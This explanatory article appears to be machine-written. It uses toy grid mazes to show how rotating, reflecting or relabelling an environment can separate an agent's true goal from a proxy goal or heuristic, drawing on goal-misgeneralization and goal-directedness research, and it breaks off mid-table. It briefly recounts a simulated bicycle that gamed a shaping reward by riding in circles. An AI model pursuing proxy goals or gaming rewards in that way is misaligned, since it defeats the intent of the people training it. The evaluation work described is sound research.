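# Using symmetry and invariance transformations of environments to separate goals from heuristics

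## Telling goals from heuristics by changing the environment

In computer science, an agent is anything that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a rat, a chess program, a robot or a language model that moves a piece around a board. An agent that repeatedly reaches the same target may have that target as its goal, or it may be following a rule that takes no account of the target but works as long as the environment stays the way it was when the agent learned the rule. To find out which, an experimenter can rotate the environment, reflect it, rename its parts or describe it in other terms, keeping the problem equally hard, and then compare the agent's behaviour with what pursuit of the target would predict. This method relies on symmetry. Rotating a maze also rotates the path to its exit, but it doesn't change a habit such as "go right".

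### Three agents and a piece of cheese

In a simple example, a simulated mouse starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid, with cheese at the top right. Walls may fill some of the other squares, but one route is always open: up, right, right, up. Each of the four squares off that route is either open or walled, so there are sixteen possible training mazes, all with the cheese in the same corner. This is a smaller version of an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), in which a trained network kept heading for the top-right corner of its mazes after the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere.

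Suppose training has produced three agents. The cheese-seeker locates the cheese and takes a shortest path to it. The corner-seeker takes a shortest path to the top-right corner, whatever is there. The move-repeater ignores the board and always moves up, right, right, up. Assume the first two agents also take that route when several routes tie for shortest. All three then make the same four moves and eat the cheese in all sixteen mazes, so further testing in those mazes could not distinguish them.

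Now take one of the training mazes and give it a quarter-turn anticlockwise (M is the mouse, C the cheese, # a wall):

```
training maze      turned maze

  .  #  C            C  .  .
  .  .  .            #  .  #
  M  #  .            .  .  M
```

The cheese-seeker goes left, up, up, left and eats. The corner-seeker goes left, up, up, right and ends on an empty square. The move-repeater never leaves its starting square, because each of its four moves runs into either the wall above it or the edge of the board to its right.

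One changed maze was enough to tell the three agents apart, but not every change would have worked. If the experimenter had moved only the cheese, to the top left, the corner-seeker and the move-repeater would both still have ended up at the top right. If the experimenter had moved only the mouse, to the bottom right, all three agents would have reached the cheese, the move-repeater by going up, bumping twice against the edge, and going up again. Real networks are also less consistent than these three agents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that the network Langosco and colleagues trained sometimes goes to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, depending on the maze.

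### The maze as a Markov decision process

The standard formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its grid mazes this way, and the nine-square board can be described the same way. The state is the square the mouse is on, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The transition function gives the next state for every state and action. The mouse moves to the neighbouring square if that square is open, and otherwise stays put. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the mouse got there. The reward is a number given after each move, here 1 if the move reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

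The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, cheese reached on the fourth move is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and cheese reached on the sixth is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the direct route is worth more than a detour. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards.

A policy is the rule, learned or programmed, by which an agent chooses an action in each state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The move-repeater's choice depends on how many moves it has already made, so that count has to be part of the state for its rule to be a policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the term "level" for one setting of everything that varies between mazes, such as the walls and the position of the cheese. Each level is its own MDP, and a policy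 in that paper takes both the level and the state as input.

### Goal, proxy goal and heuristic

Reward is a score that the designer builds into the environment, and an agent can earn it without aiming for it. A goal is an outcome that the agent itself pursues, adjusting its behaviour when circumstances change. A proxy goal is a goal that coincided with the intended one in training but is not the same. A heuristic is a rule that relies on surface features, such as a direction, a position or a name, and works without tracking the outcome.

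The cheese-seeker therefore has the intended goal, the corner-seeker has a proxy goal, and the move-repeater has a heuristic. The corner-seeker is harder to classify because "go to the top right" is a rule tied to a position. Reaching the corner still counts as a goal because the agent finds a new route there when a wall blocks the old one. The same rule is a heuristic with respect to the cheese, so whether an agent is "goal-directed" depends on which goal is meant.

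Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "goal" to mean the reward function, which lets them define exactly which mazes can separate two goals. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. All sixteen training mazes are non-distinguishing. A level is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. In the turned maze, a mouse that walks to the corner and stays there earns 0, while the best possible return is 0.73, so the maze distinguishes corner from cheese by any margin below 0.73.

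They also prove that training may fail to eliminate a corner-seeker even when it includes a few distinguishing mazes. Training never reaches the exact optimum, but stops within some tolerance of it. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that tolerance, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still count as successful. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of a hundred, the corner-seeker loses at most a hundredth of the return.

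*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formalises the distinction between a goal and a rule. It describes a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which description an observed path favours. Langosco and colleagues ran this calculation on a small grid, for a policy that solves one maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. In the unchanged maze, the probability of "agent" was 0.9999. They then changed the maze and considered three ways the policy might behave. The probability was still 0.9999 if the policy reached the goal wherever it was, or if it went to the goal's old location. It was 0.07 if the policy had memorised the path and moved at random off it.

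The memorising policy would have produced the same path and the same 0.9999 in the unchanged maze, and the figure fell only because the maze was changed. The calculation does not yet distinguish a policy that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the corner, since a policy that competently pursues the wrong target still counts as an agent. Finding the target takes a further step, comparing how well each possible goal fits the path.

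### Would the agent act differently if the world worked differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by this definition.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a strip of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70; if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the right with probability 0.1, these two results swap, and a mouse that is after the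 cheese switches to left once it has learned of the change over repeated trials. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way with probability 0.75, because choosing left is then the better way to end up on the right.

Kenton and colleagues use such experiments to draw a graph of which variables respond to changes in which others. The experimenter changes the slipperiness and the cheese probabilities, which they call mechanism variables because they govern how the ordinary, "object-level" variables (the mouse's choice, its position, its meal) depend on each other. The graph also distinguishes an agent's goals from the means it uses to reach them. To test whether a variable is a goal, the experimenter cuts the link between it and everything downstream and checks whether the agent still adapts. If the mouse's position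 no longer affects whether it gets cheese, a cheese-seeking mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that position was only a means of getting cheese.

This recipe works well for the nine-square maze. The quarter-turn breaks the link between the top-right corner and the cheese. After that, a wall near the corner affects the cheese-seeker only if it also stands between the mouse and the cheese, while the corner-seeker still goes around it. The move-repeater never responds to walls, just as the rock never responds to the pipe.

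Strictly, though, Kenton and colleagues would not call the trained mice agents. Suppose someone rewires the controls so that "up" moves the mouse left. The policies of all three mice are frozen after training, so the mice would keep issuing the commands they would have issued before, just as a thermostat would if its heater began to cool the room. The training process would adapt, because running it again with the new controls would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the training process an agent but usually not the learned policy, and they count a thermostat as an agent only together with the people who design it.

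That may explain where simple systems get their purposefulness, but it doesn't help sort the mice. If the cheese had been at the bottom right all along, the processes that made the corner-seeker and the move-repeater would have made something else. All three training processes adapt to the cheese, even though the mice they produce differ.

To sort the products, one has to treat the maze's layout as part of how actions affect the world, and count the mouse's way of moving in each layout as a separate policy. Under this description, the cheese-seeker adapts its policy to the layout. If the layout is instead treated as something the mouse sees, the cheese-seeker has a single fixed policy for every layout and does not adapt, even though its behaviour is the same. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) generalises this objection: one can write the same causal model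 with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in one version but not the other. A commenter on *Discovering Agents*, the team's online summary of its paper, likewise objected that nothing in the formalism determines which variables are mechanisms. The objection does not rule out testing by intervention, but it does mean that the yes-or-no verdict depends on a modelling choice that needs defending.

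### How well does a goal predict what the agent does?

MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that one may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

1. Pick a utility function, which is a score for outcomes, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.
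2. For each level of success that is attainable, find the most random policy that attains it. This gives a model of an agent that pursues the utility with that degree of competence and has no other leanings. In simple cases the model chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is 0 for random behaviour and grows with competence.
3. Find the β that best predicts what the system does, as measured by the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choices.
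4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

In one worked example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse scores −0.50, and a coin-flip prediction scores −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

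The nine-square maze is small enough for the same arithmetic. Let an episode last four moves, with utility 1 if the mouse ends on the target and 0 otherwise. Four moves with four options each make 256 possible sequences, and in either of the mazes drawn above exactly one of them ends on the cheese. A mouse that plays it scores log 256, or 5.55. For a mouse that plays any other sequence, the best available model is one that avoids the target and spreads its bets over the other 255 sequences, which yields log (256/255), or 0.004. (MEG gives steady avoidance of an outcome the same credit as steady pursuit.)

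| Agent | Training maze, "cheese" | Training maze, "corner" | Turned maze, "cheese" | Turned maze, "corner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeker | 5.55 | 5.55 | 5.55 | 0.004 |
| Corner-seeker | 5.55 | 5.55 | 0.004 | 5.55 |
| Move-repeater | 5.55 | 5.55 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

In the training maze every entry is the same. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the circumstances observed, so a spurious goal can score well because it correlates with the real one. They suggest computing MEG under interventions of the kind that Kenton and colleagues use, but leave this to future work. The two accounts therefore need the same experiment, even though they differ on what an agent is.

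The move-repeater's low scores hold only for the two goals on the list. If we add a utility function that rewards every step on the starting square, its score in the turned maze rises to 1.15, since three of the four possible moves would have kept it there. If the utility function is defined over the mouse's own moves, it gets the full 5.55, because playing up, right, right, up then counts as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions in this sense. They conclude that MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, though *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)* goes further and denies that any objective measurement is possible. In a practical test, it is therefore better to name the candidate goals before looking at the behaviour.

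The score also depends on how hard the target is to reach. Removing all the walls from the training maze raises the number of four-move sequences that reach the cheese from one to six. A mouse that moves up, right, right, up then scores only 3.75, although its behavior is the same. In a four-by-ten grid, MacDermott and colleagues found that an optimal policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when they widened the target from one square to three (at four squares it was 18.9). Reaching a target is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing it when many ways of behaving would reach it, so a good test maze has few routes to the target.

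### Pursuit and ability

A mouse that doesn't reach the cheese may not be seeking it, or may be unable to find the way. A test for goals therefore has to separate what an agent is trying to bring about from its capability, which is what it could bring about if it made full use of its abilities. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how the agent fails. The corner-seeker in the turned maze is as skilled as before and takes a shortest path around two walls, but it goes to the wrong square. They call this goal misgeneralization. The move-repeater gets stuck against a wall, which they call a capability generalization failure. But a cheese-seeker with poor eyesight might get stuck against the same wall, so this kind of failure doesn't show whether the agent was seeking the cheese.

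Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure ability separately and divide it out. Their score is

(achieved return − random return) / (attainable return − random return),

where the attainable return is what an agent with these particular abilities would get if it used them fully. Suppose that random moves reach the cheese in 10% of episodes, that a mouse with this one's eyesight and memory could manage 60%, and that it does manage 50%. The score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The mouse fails half the time and is still most of the way to full pursuit.

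To estimate the attainable return, Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts, test each part alone, and simulate how well an agent with those skills would do on the whole task. In spring 2025 they tried this on eight language models with block-stacking tasks. Most models could estimate a block's height reasonably well from noisy measurements when that was the entire task. They did much worse when it was a step towards building a tower, often because they stopped measuring too soon, so they were not fully using an ability they had. The method depends on finding parts that together make up the whole task, which is easier for stacking blocks than for most tasks people give language models.

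Experimenters can also control for ability by keeping the difficulty constant. Arghal and colleagues warn that limited capability can look like a lack of goal-directedness, and their tests include "iso-difficulty transformations" such as rotation and reflection, which preserve the grid size, obstacle density and shortest path length. The quarter-turn of the cheese maze is one example. Both versions have nine squares, two walls and a four-move solution, so the turned maze is no harder for an agent that solved the original by planning a path to the cheese. If the experimenter had instead moved the cheese into a maze of two hundred squares, a failure would have been hard to interpret, because the agent might have been pursuing the cheese but unable to solve the larger maze.

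Several fields have arrived at this kind of test while working on different problems. Psychologists distinguish habits, which persist largely regardless of the outcome's value, from actions that an animal selects for their outcome. Because a rat cannot report why it acted, they change the maze or the food and observe what it does. Software testers often do not know the correct output for any single input, but they know how the outputs for two related inputs must be related. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. For example, a route planner violates one if it gives a different distance when the same map is turned on its side. Some researchers who study neural networks set up cue conflicts, in which the target and a feature that used to accompany it are in different places. Others build networks whose output must rotate when the input rotates, a property known as equivariance.

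## When a changed environment poses the same problem

The quarter-turn of the cheese maze kept the number of squares, the number of walls and the length of the shortest path. Two mazes can agree on all three measures and still pose different problems, so a stricter standard is useful. Two environments are isomorphic if renaming the states and actions of one makes it identical to the other. Every solution of one then translates into a solution of the other.

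### Isomorphic environments

Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, define an isomorphism by two kinds of map. The state map, f, pairs each state s of the first environment with exactly one state f(s) of the second, leaving none over. For each state s there is also an action map, g_s, which pairs the actions available in s with those available in f(s) in the same one-to-one way. The maps have to preserve transition probabilities and rewards:

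P(s, a, s′) = P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′))

R(s, a) = R′(f(s), g_s(a))

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, R(s, a) is the expected reward, and the primed functions belong to the second environment. The discount factor is the same in both.

A quarter-turn anticlockwise moves the square in row r and column c (counting from the top left) to row 4 − c and column r. Up becomes left, left becomes down, down becomes right, and right becomes up. In the training maze, moving right from the centre leads to the middle of the right-hand column. The matching move in the turned maze is up from the centre, which leads to the middle of the top row, where the turn put the middle of the right-hand column. Bumps also carry over, because the wall to the right of the mouse's starting square is now above it, so "up" fails in the turned maze where "right" failed before.

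An isomorphism from an environment to itself is a symmetry of that environment. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cart that has to balance a pole. If the pole falls to the right, the cart needs to make the mirror image of the response it would make if the pole fell to the left. An experimenter testing for goals usually needs the more general case of an isomorphism between two different environments, such as two mazes.

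### Why the solution carries over

The value of a state is the highest expected return that any policy can get from there. Value iteration computes it in sweeps, starting with 0 everywhere. Each sweep scores every action in a state as its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, using values from the previous sweep. It then sets the state's value to the highest of these scores.

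In the training maze, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, the first sweep gives 1 to the square below the cheese and leaves the rest at 0. The second gives 0.9 to the two open squares next to that one, the third gives 0.81 to the middle of the left-hand column, and the fourth gives 0.73 to the two left-hand corners. Further sweeps change nothing. In the turned maze the same numbers appear in the same sweeps, in the squares to which the turn carried them:

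```
training maze           turned maze

0.73   #     C          C     1     0.9
0.81   0.9   1          #     0.9   #
0.73   #     0.9        0.73  0.81  0.73
```

Ravindran (2004) proves by induction in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that this always happens. Let V_m(s) be the value of state s after m sweeps in the first environment, and V′_m the corresponding value in the second.

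1. Before the first sweep, all values in both environments are 0, so V_0(s) = V′_0(f(s)).
2. Suppose that V_m(s) = V′_m(f(s)) for every state. In the next sweep, action a in state s scores R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V_m(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.
3. Each term equals its counterpart in the second environment, so the score is also R′(f(s), g_s(a)) + γ Σ P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) V′_m(f(s′)). Because f is one-to-one and leaves no state over, this sum covers every state of the second environment once. It is therefore the score of g_s(a) in f(s).
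4. The actions in s and in f(s) have the same scores, pair by pair, so the best scores are equal and V_{m+1}(s) = V′_{m+1}(f(s)).

When γ is below 1, the sweeps converge to the true values, so the true values also agree. An action is therefore best in s exactly when its translation is best in f(s).

Van der Pol and colleagues distinguish two ways a function's output can behave when its input is transformed. A function is invariant under a transformation L if f(L[x]) = f(x), so the output stays the same. It is equivariant if f(L[x]) = K[f(x)], where K is the matching transformation of the output. The value of the mouse's starting square is invariant under the quarter-turn, at 0.73 in both mazes. The best move from that square is equivariant, because it is up in one maze and left in the other. The move-repeater's choice is invariant, but a solution's has to be equivariant. Its route would solve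 the turned maze if it were turned too, but the move-repeater doesn't take that turned route. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it is about the mazes and doesn't constrain what the mouse does.

The proof shows that the two environments have matching sets of best actions, but an agent may choose any action in the set. Suppose the maze has no walls and a cheese-seeker goes up before it goes sideways whenever both are equally good. It goes up, up, right, right in the original maze and up, up, left, left after the quarter-turn. Rotating its old route would give left, left, up, up. Both routes in the turned maze are shortest paths to the cheese, so an experimenter should check whether the new route is among the best ones, not whether it is the old route rotated.

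### Merging states and adding detail

If the maps can send several states or actions to the same image, they form a homomorphism. The transition condition then requires the chance of reaching an image state to equal the total chance of reaching any of the states that merge into it. The same induction still works. Ravindran's example is an open grid with the goal in the top-right corner. Squares that mirror each other across the diagonal through that corner can merge, because going right from one is as good as going up from the other. This reduces a three-by-three grid from nine states to six, and a best policy for the six yields a best policy for the nine.

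Not every homomorphism comes from a symmetry. In another of Ravindran's examples, a first state leads to one of three middle states, with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and all three lead to the same reward. Exchanging the middle states is not a symmetry because their probabilities differ, but the states can still be merged. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a different condition, a linear relationship between value functions, and studies when a policy that is best for the merged states remains best in the original process.

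An experimenter can use homomorphisms to identify details that can be added to an environment without changing the problem. Suppose the floor of the maze changes colour at random after every move. A state now consists of a square and a colour, and ignoring the colour is a homomorphism onto the plain maze. The coloured maze has more states, but each has the same value as its square in the plain maze, and the best move does not depend on the colour.

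Checking a proposed map only requires comparing the transitions and rewards one by one, but finding a map is harder. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, show that finding the symmetries of an MDP is polynomially equivalent to deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic. In practice, experimenters avoid the search by starting from a transformation they already know to be an isomorphism.

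### The eight symmetries of the square

A square grid has eight such transformations, if doing nothing counts as one. Transposition exchanges rows and columns, so the square in row r and column c goes to row c and column r. This is a reflection in the diagonal that runs from top left to bottom right. Applied to the training maze, the eight give the following problems:

| Transformation | Mouse | Cheese | Solution | Rows become columns? |
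|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | bottom left | top right | up, right, right, up | no |
| Left-right reflection | bottom right | top left | up, left, left, up | no |
| Top-bottom reflection | top left | bottom right | down, right, right, down | no |
| Half-turn | top right | bottom left | down, left, left, down | no |
| Transposition | top right | bottom left | left, down, down, left | yes |
| Reflection in the other diagonal | bottom left | top right | right, up, up, right | yes |
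| Quarter-turn anticlockwise | bottom right | top left | left, up, up, left | yes |
| Quarter-turn clockwise | top left | bottom right | right, down, down, right | yes |

The quarter-turn anticlockwise is a transposition followed by a top-bottom reflection. The transposition takes the square in row r and column c to row c and column r, and the reflection then takes it to row 4 − c and column r, as the quarter-turn does. Transposition and top-bottom reflection together generate all eight symmetries of the square. An agent that responds correctly to every transposition and every top-bottom reflection will therefore respond correctly to every rotation, so rotation is not an independent test. This affects how to interpret studies that use several of these changes side by side, such as the maze study by Arghal and colleagues, which used four transformations.

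### Turning the maze or turning the controls

When the experimenter turned the cheese maze, "up" still moved the mouse towards the top of the screen. *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (Park, Biza and colleagues, 2022) describes the same arrangement in a small block world, where after a quarter-turn of the blocks the action "up" has to become "left" to have the corresponding effect.

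Now suppose the experimenter turns the controls along with the picture, so that the command "up" moves the mouse left on the screen. The result is again isomorphic to the original maze, but this time each command corresponds to itself. The move-repeater issues up, right, right, up, travels left, up, up, left, and eats the cheese. The cheese-seeker looks at the picture, issues "left", and moves down into the edge of the board. If nobody has told it about the new controls and it cannot learn, it stays there. The picture has made the same quarter-turn as before, but the two mice's results are reversed, so a report of such a test has to state whether the controls were turned too.

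Changing the controls alone is a form of relabelling, which changes names or symbols but keeps the relations between them. There are 24 ways to match the four commands to the four directions, and each gives an environment isomorphic to the original. Only eight of the 24 correspond to a rotation or reflection of the screen. An experimenter can also relabel what the agent sees, for example by drawing the cheese as K and the walls as dots, or by giving the squares new names.

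If the experimenter gives the agent a key to the new labels, the agent has everything it needs to translate its old solution. Without a key, the two environments are still isomorphic, but the agent must also work out which of the possible environments it is in. In open space, a mouse that can learn within an episode needs only a few trial moves to discover how its controls have been rewired. A mouse with a frozen policy can't learn from those moves, so its failure after an unannounced change is weak evidence about its goal.

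Reparametrisation changes the coordinates or units. The mouse's position can be given as a row and a column, a number from 1 to 9, or a distance and an angle from the centre. As long as each square has exactly one description, the renaming is an isomorphism. Changing the unit of time also requires changing the discount factor, because it applies per step. If the mouse now needs two half-steps to cross a square, γ has to rise from 0.9 to √0.9, about 0.95, so that a detour reduces the discounted reward by the same proportion as before.

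### Changing the rewards

A change to the rewards breaks the second condition for an isomorphism, but some changes leave the best policies unchanged. The simplest is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. If the cheese is worth 10 instead of 1, the four-move route is worth 7.3 instead of 0.73, and every other value is also ten times larger.

This holds for agents that always choose a best action. Many models of imperfect agents assume instead that an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is the action's value minus that of the best action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that rescaling the rewards does not preserve such a policy. In the starting square of the training maze, "up" is best, and each of the other three moves is a bump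 that delays the mouse by one step. A mouse with β = 10 goes up with probability 0.41 if the cheese is worth 1, and with probability 0.998 if it is worth 10. Scaling up the rewards may therefore make a noisy agent more reliable without changing its goal.

Adding rewards along the way is riskier. In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the bonus on each lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for a move from s to s′ the amount

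F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Whatever the agent gains by moving to a state of higher potential, it gives back when it returns. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the bonuses over an episode of N moves. The intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The potential of the first state is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect the choice between them. If the task never ends, γ^N shrinks towards 0 and the other extra term disappears. If the task does end, the potential of the final state can affect which policy is best. Grześ gives an example with two exits, one with reward 0 and potential 1000, the other with reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with reward 0 whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential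 to 0 wherever an episode stops fixes this.

Adding the same constant c to the reward for every move does not change which policy is best in a task that never ends, because every policy gains c/(1 − γ). Nor does it if all episodes have the same fixed length. In the cheese maze, though, the episode ends when the mouse eats. From the square below the cheese, eating gives 1 + c, while staying away forever gives c + 0.9c + 0.81c + …, or 10c. If c is greater than 1/9, the best policy is never to eat.

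A negative constant has the opposite effect. If we replace the wall to the right of the mouse's starting square with a hole that ends the episode without reward, and subtract 0.5 from the reward for each move, the mouse should jump into the hole. Jumping gives −0.5, while walking to the cheese gives 0.73 − 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73), or −0.99. The formula for shaping explains why the two kinds of task differ. A constant bonus of c comes from a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, and that potential is not 0 where the episode ends.

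Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policies unless one knows more about the environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that shaping preserves them for any transition probabilities and any starting state. Skalse and colleagues work out which other reward changes preserve the best policies when the environment is fixed. On the icy strip from the previous section, suppose that a mouse that chooses right gets 1 extra if it goes right and loses 3 if it slips left. Its average reward stays the same, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. If the ice gets worse and the two probabilities swap, the same changes lower its average reward by 2 per attempt. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions that are equivalent in this way under one set of transitions can differ arbitrarily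 under another. An experimenter who changes the rewards and the maze together should keep to reward changes that preserve the best policies in both mazes.

### Swapping the start and the goal

Another way to change a maze is to swap the mouse and the cheese. If every move is reversible, the shortest path keeps its length, because the mouse can walk the old path backwards. This argument fails if the maze has a ledge that the mouse can jump down from but not climb. Ravindran mentions Missionaries and Cannibals, a river-crossing puzzle in which a solver can reverse the solution to one part of the crossing and use it for the other part.

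Equal path length does not make the swapped maze isomorphic to the original. The walls have stayed in place while the cheese has moved, and there may be no renaming that fits both facts. In the training maze drawn earlier there happens to be one, since a half-turn exchanges mouse and cheese and leaves the walls as they were. Most of the sixteen training mazes have no such symmetry. One of them is this:

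```
original         swapped

#  #  C          #  #  M
.  .  .          .  .  .
M  #  .          C  #  .
```

The shortest solution takes four moves in both versions. In the original, the values of the open squares other than the cheese's are 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. In the swapped maze they are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.73, because the dead end at the bottom right was two moves from the cheese and is now four. Isomorphic mazes have the same list of values, so these two are not isomorphic. A mouse that moves at random needs 44 moves on average to find the cheese in the original and 52 in the swapped version. The swap is therefore an iso-difficulty transformation if difficulty is measured by the shortest path, but not if it is measured by how easily a mouse moving at random finds the cheese.

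### Hard for whom?

An isomorphism preserves every measure of difficulty that depends only on states, actions, transitions and rewards, including the 44 moves of the random mouse. A particular solver may still find one version harder than the other, because it works from a description of the environment and its skills may depend on how that description is laid out.

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, measured how much longer people take to recognize an object's shape when it is rotated. They showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings of objects built from ten cubes. The subjects pulled one lever if the two objects had the same shape and another if they were mirror images. For objects of the same shape, the time to answer rose in a straight line with the angle between them, from about one second at 0° to between four and six seconds at 180°,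 or roughly 60° per second. Only 3.2% of all answers were wrong, so the subjects could do the task at every angle. A two-second time limit would have made many of them fail at the larger angles, even though their goal would have been the same.

The subjects said that they imagined one object turning until it matched the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes objections to that explanation, including the suggestion that people compare the objects part by part. On either account, people take longer because the objects are oriented differently.

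Which transformations make a problem harder also depends on the solver. Shepard and Metzler's subjects were no slower when an object turned in depth than when the drawing turned in its own plane. Park and colleagues treat the two rotations as very different for image-processing networks. Turning a picture in its plane rearranges the pixels by a simple rule, but no such rule turns a photographed car to show its other side. Some networks have particular symmetries built in, so the corresponding transformations make the problem no harder for them.

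Changes to the rewards can also make learning easier or harder without affecting the solution. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that shifting all rewards by a constant makes standard learning methods do much worse in never-ending tasks, although the best policy stays the same. Shaping can make learning easier. If the potential of each state is its true value, every best move in the cheese maze earns 0 and every other move earns less, so the mouse never has to look more than one step ahead. Wiewiora (2011) proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts from different estimates of how good each action is. Shaping therefore gives the learner a better starting point, or a worse one if the potentials are badly chosen.

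For language models, the most important case is a maze written as text. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each square and each line break is one token. In a grid fifteen squares wide, neighbours in a row are adjacent tokens, while neighbours in a column are sixteen tokens apart. Transposing the maze turns a straight corridor along a row into one down a column, so its squares are no longer adjacent tokens. The two mazes are isomorphic, but the second will be harder for a model that is better at following adjacent tokens.

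We can check for this by comparing two symmetries from the table, the half-turn and the transposition. Both put the mouse at the top right and the cheese at the bottom left, but only the transposition turns rows into columns. If, over many mazes with varied walls, a model succeeds after half-turns and fails after transpositions, the text layout probably caused the failures, so they are poor evidence that the model was not seeking the cheese.

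## Which heuristics a transformation can expose

Rotating a maze does not expose rules that work the same way in any orientation. A mouse that keeps its right paw on the wall will follow the same wall after a quarter-turn and reach the cheese again, whether or not it was seeking the cheese. An experimenter therefore needs to know which rules a transformation could expose before choosing it.

### The condition for exposing a rule

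Let E be a maze, T(E) the transformed maze, and K the translation that turns a route through E into the matching route through T(E). Write r(E) for the route that a mouse following rule r takes in E. If T is an isomorphism, it can expose r only if

r(T(E)) ≠ K(r(E)).

In words, applying the rule in the transformed maze has to give something other than the transformed result of the rule in the original. The proof is short:

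1. Suppose the two routes are the same, so that r(T(E)) = K(r(E)).
2. An isomorphism preserves transitions and rewards, so a route and its translation collect the same rewards in the same order. They have the same number of moves, and either both reach the cheese or neither does.
3. The mouse therefore scores the same in T(E) as in E. If it took a shortest path to the cheese in E, it also takes one in T(E).

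If the two routes always match under a rule, the rule is equivariant under T and passes the test, even if it has nothing to do with cheese. If the mouse chooses its moves at random with fixed probabilities, the same argument applies to the probability of each route.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The cheese-seeker that goes up before it goes sideways meets the condition in a maze without walls, but it still takes a shortest path. To expose a rule, the transformation must also make the rule's new route worse on the measure the experimenter records.

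If a rule is equivariant under T and under S, it is also equivariant under T followed by S, because r(S(T(E))) = K_S(r(T(E))) = K_S(K_T(r(E))). Van der Pol and colleagues point out the same property for invariance. Since transposition and top-bottom reflection generate all eight symmetries of the square, no symmetry of the square can expose a rule that is equivariant under those two.

### Five rules in five mazes

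Here is one of the sixteen training mazes, followed by four changed versions. The diagonal reflection is across the diagonal through the top-right corner. In the last version, only the cheese has moved.

```
original    quarter-turn   left-right    diagonal      cheese
            clockwise      reflection    reflection    moved

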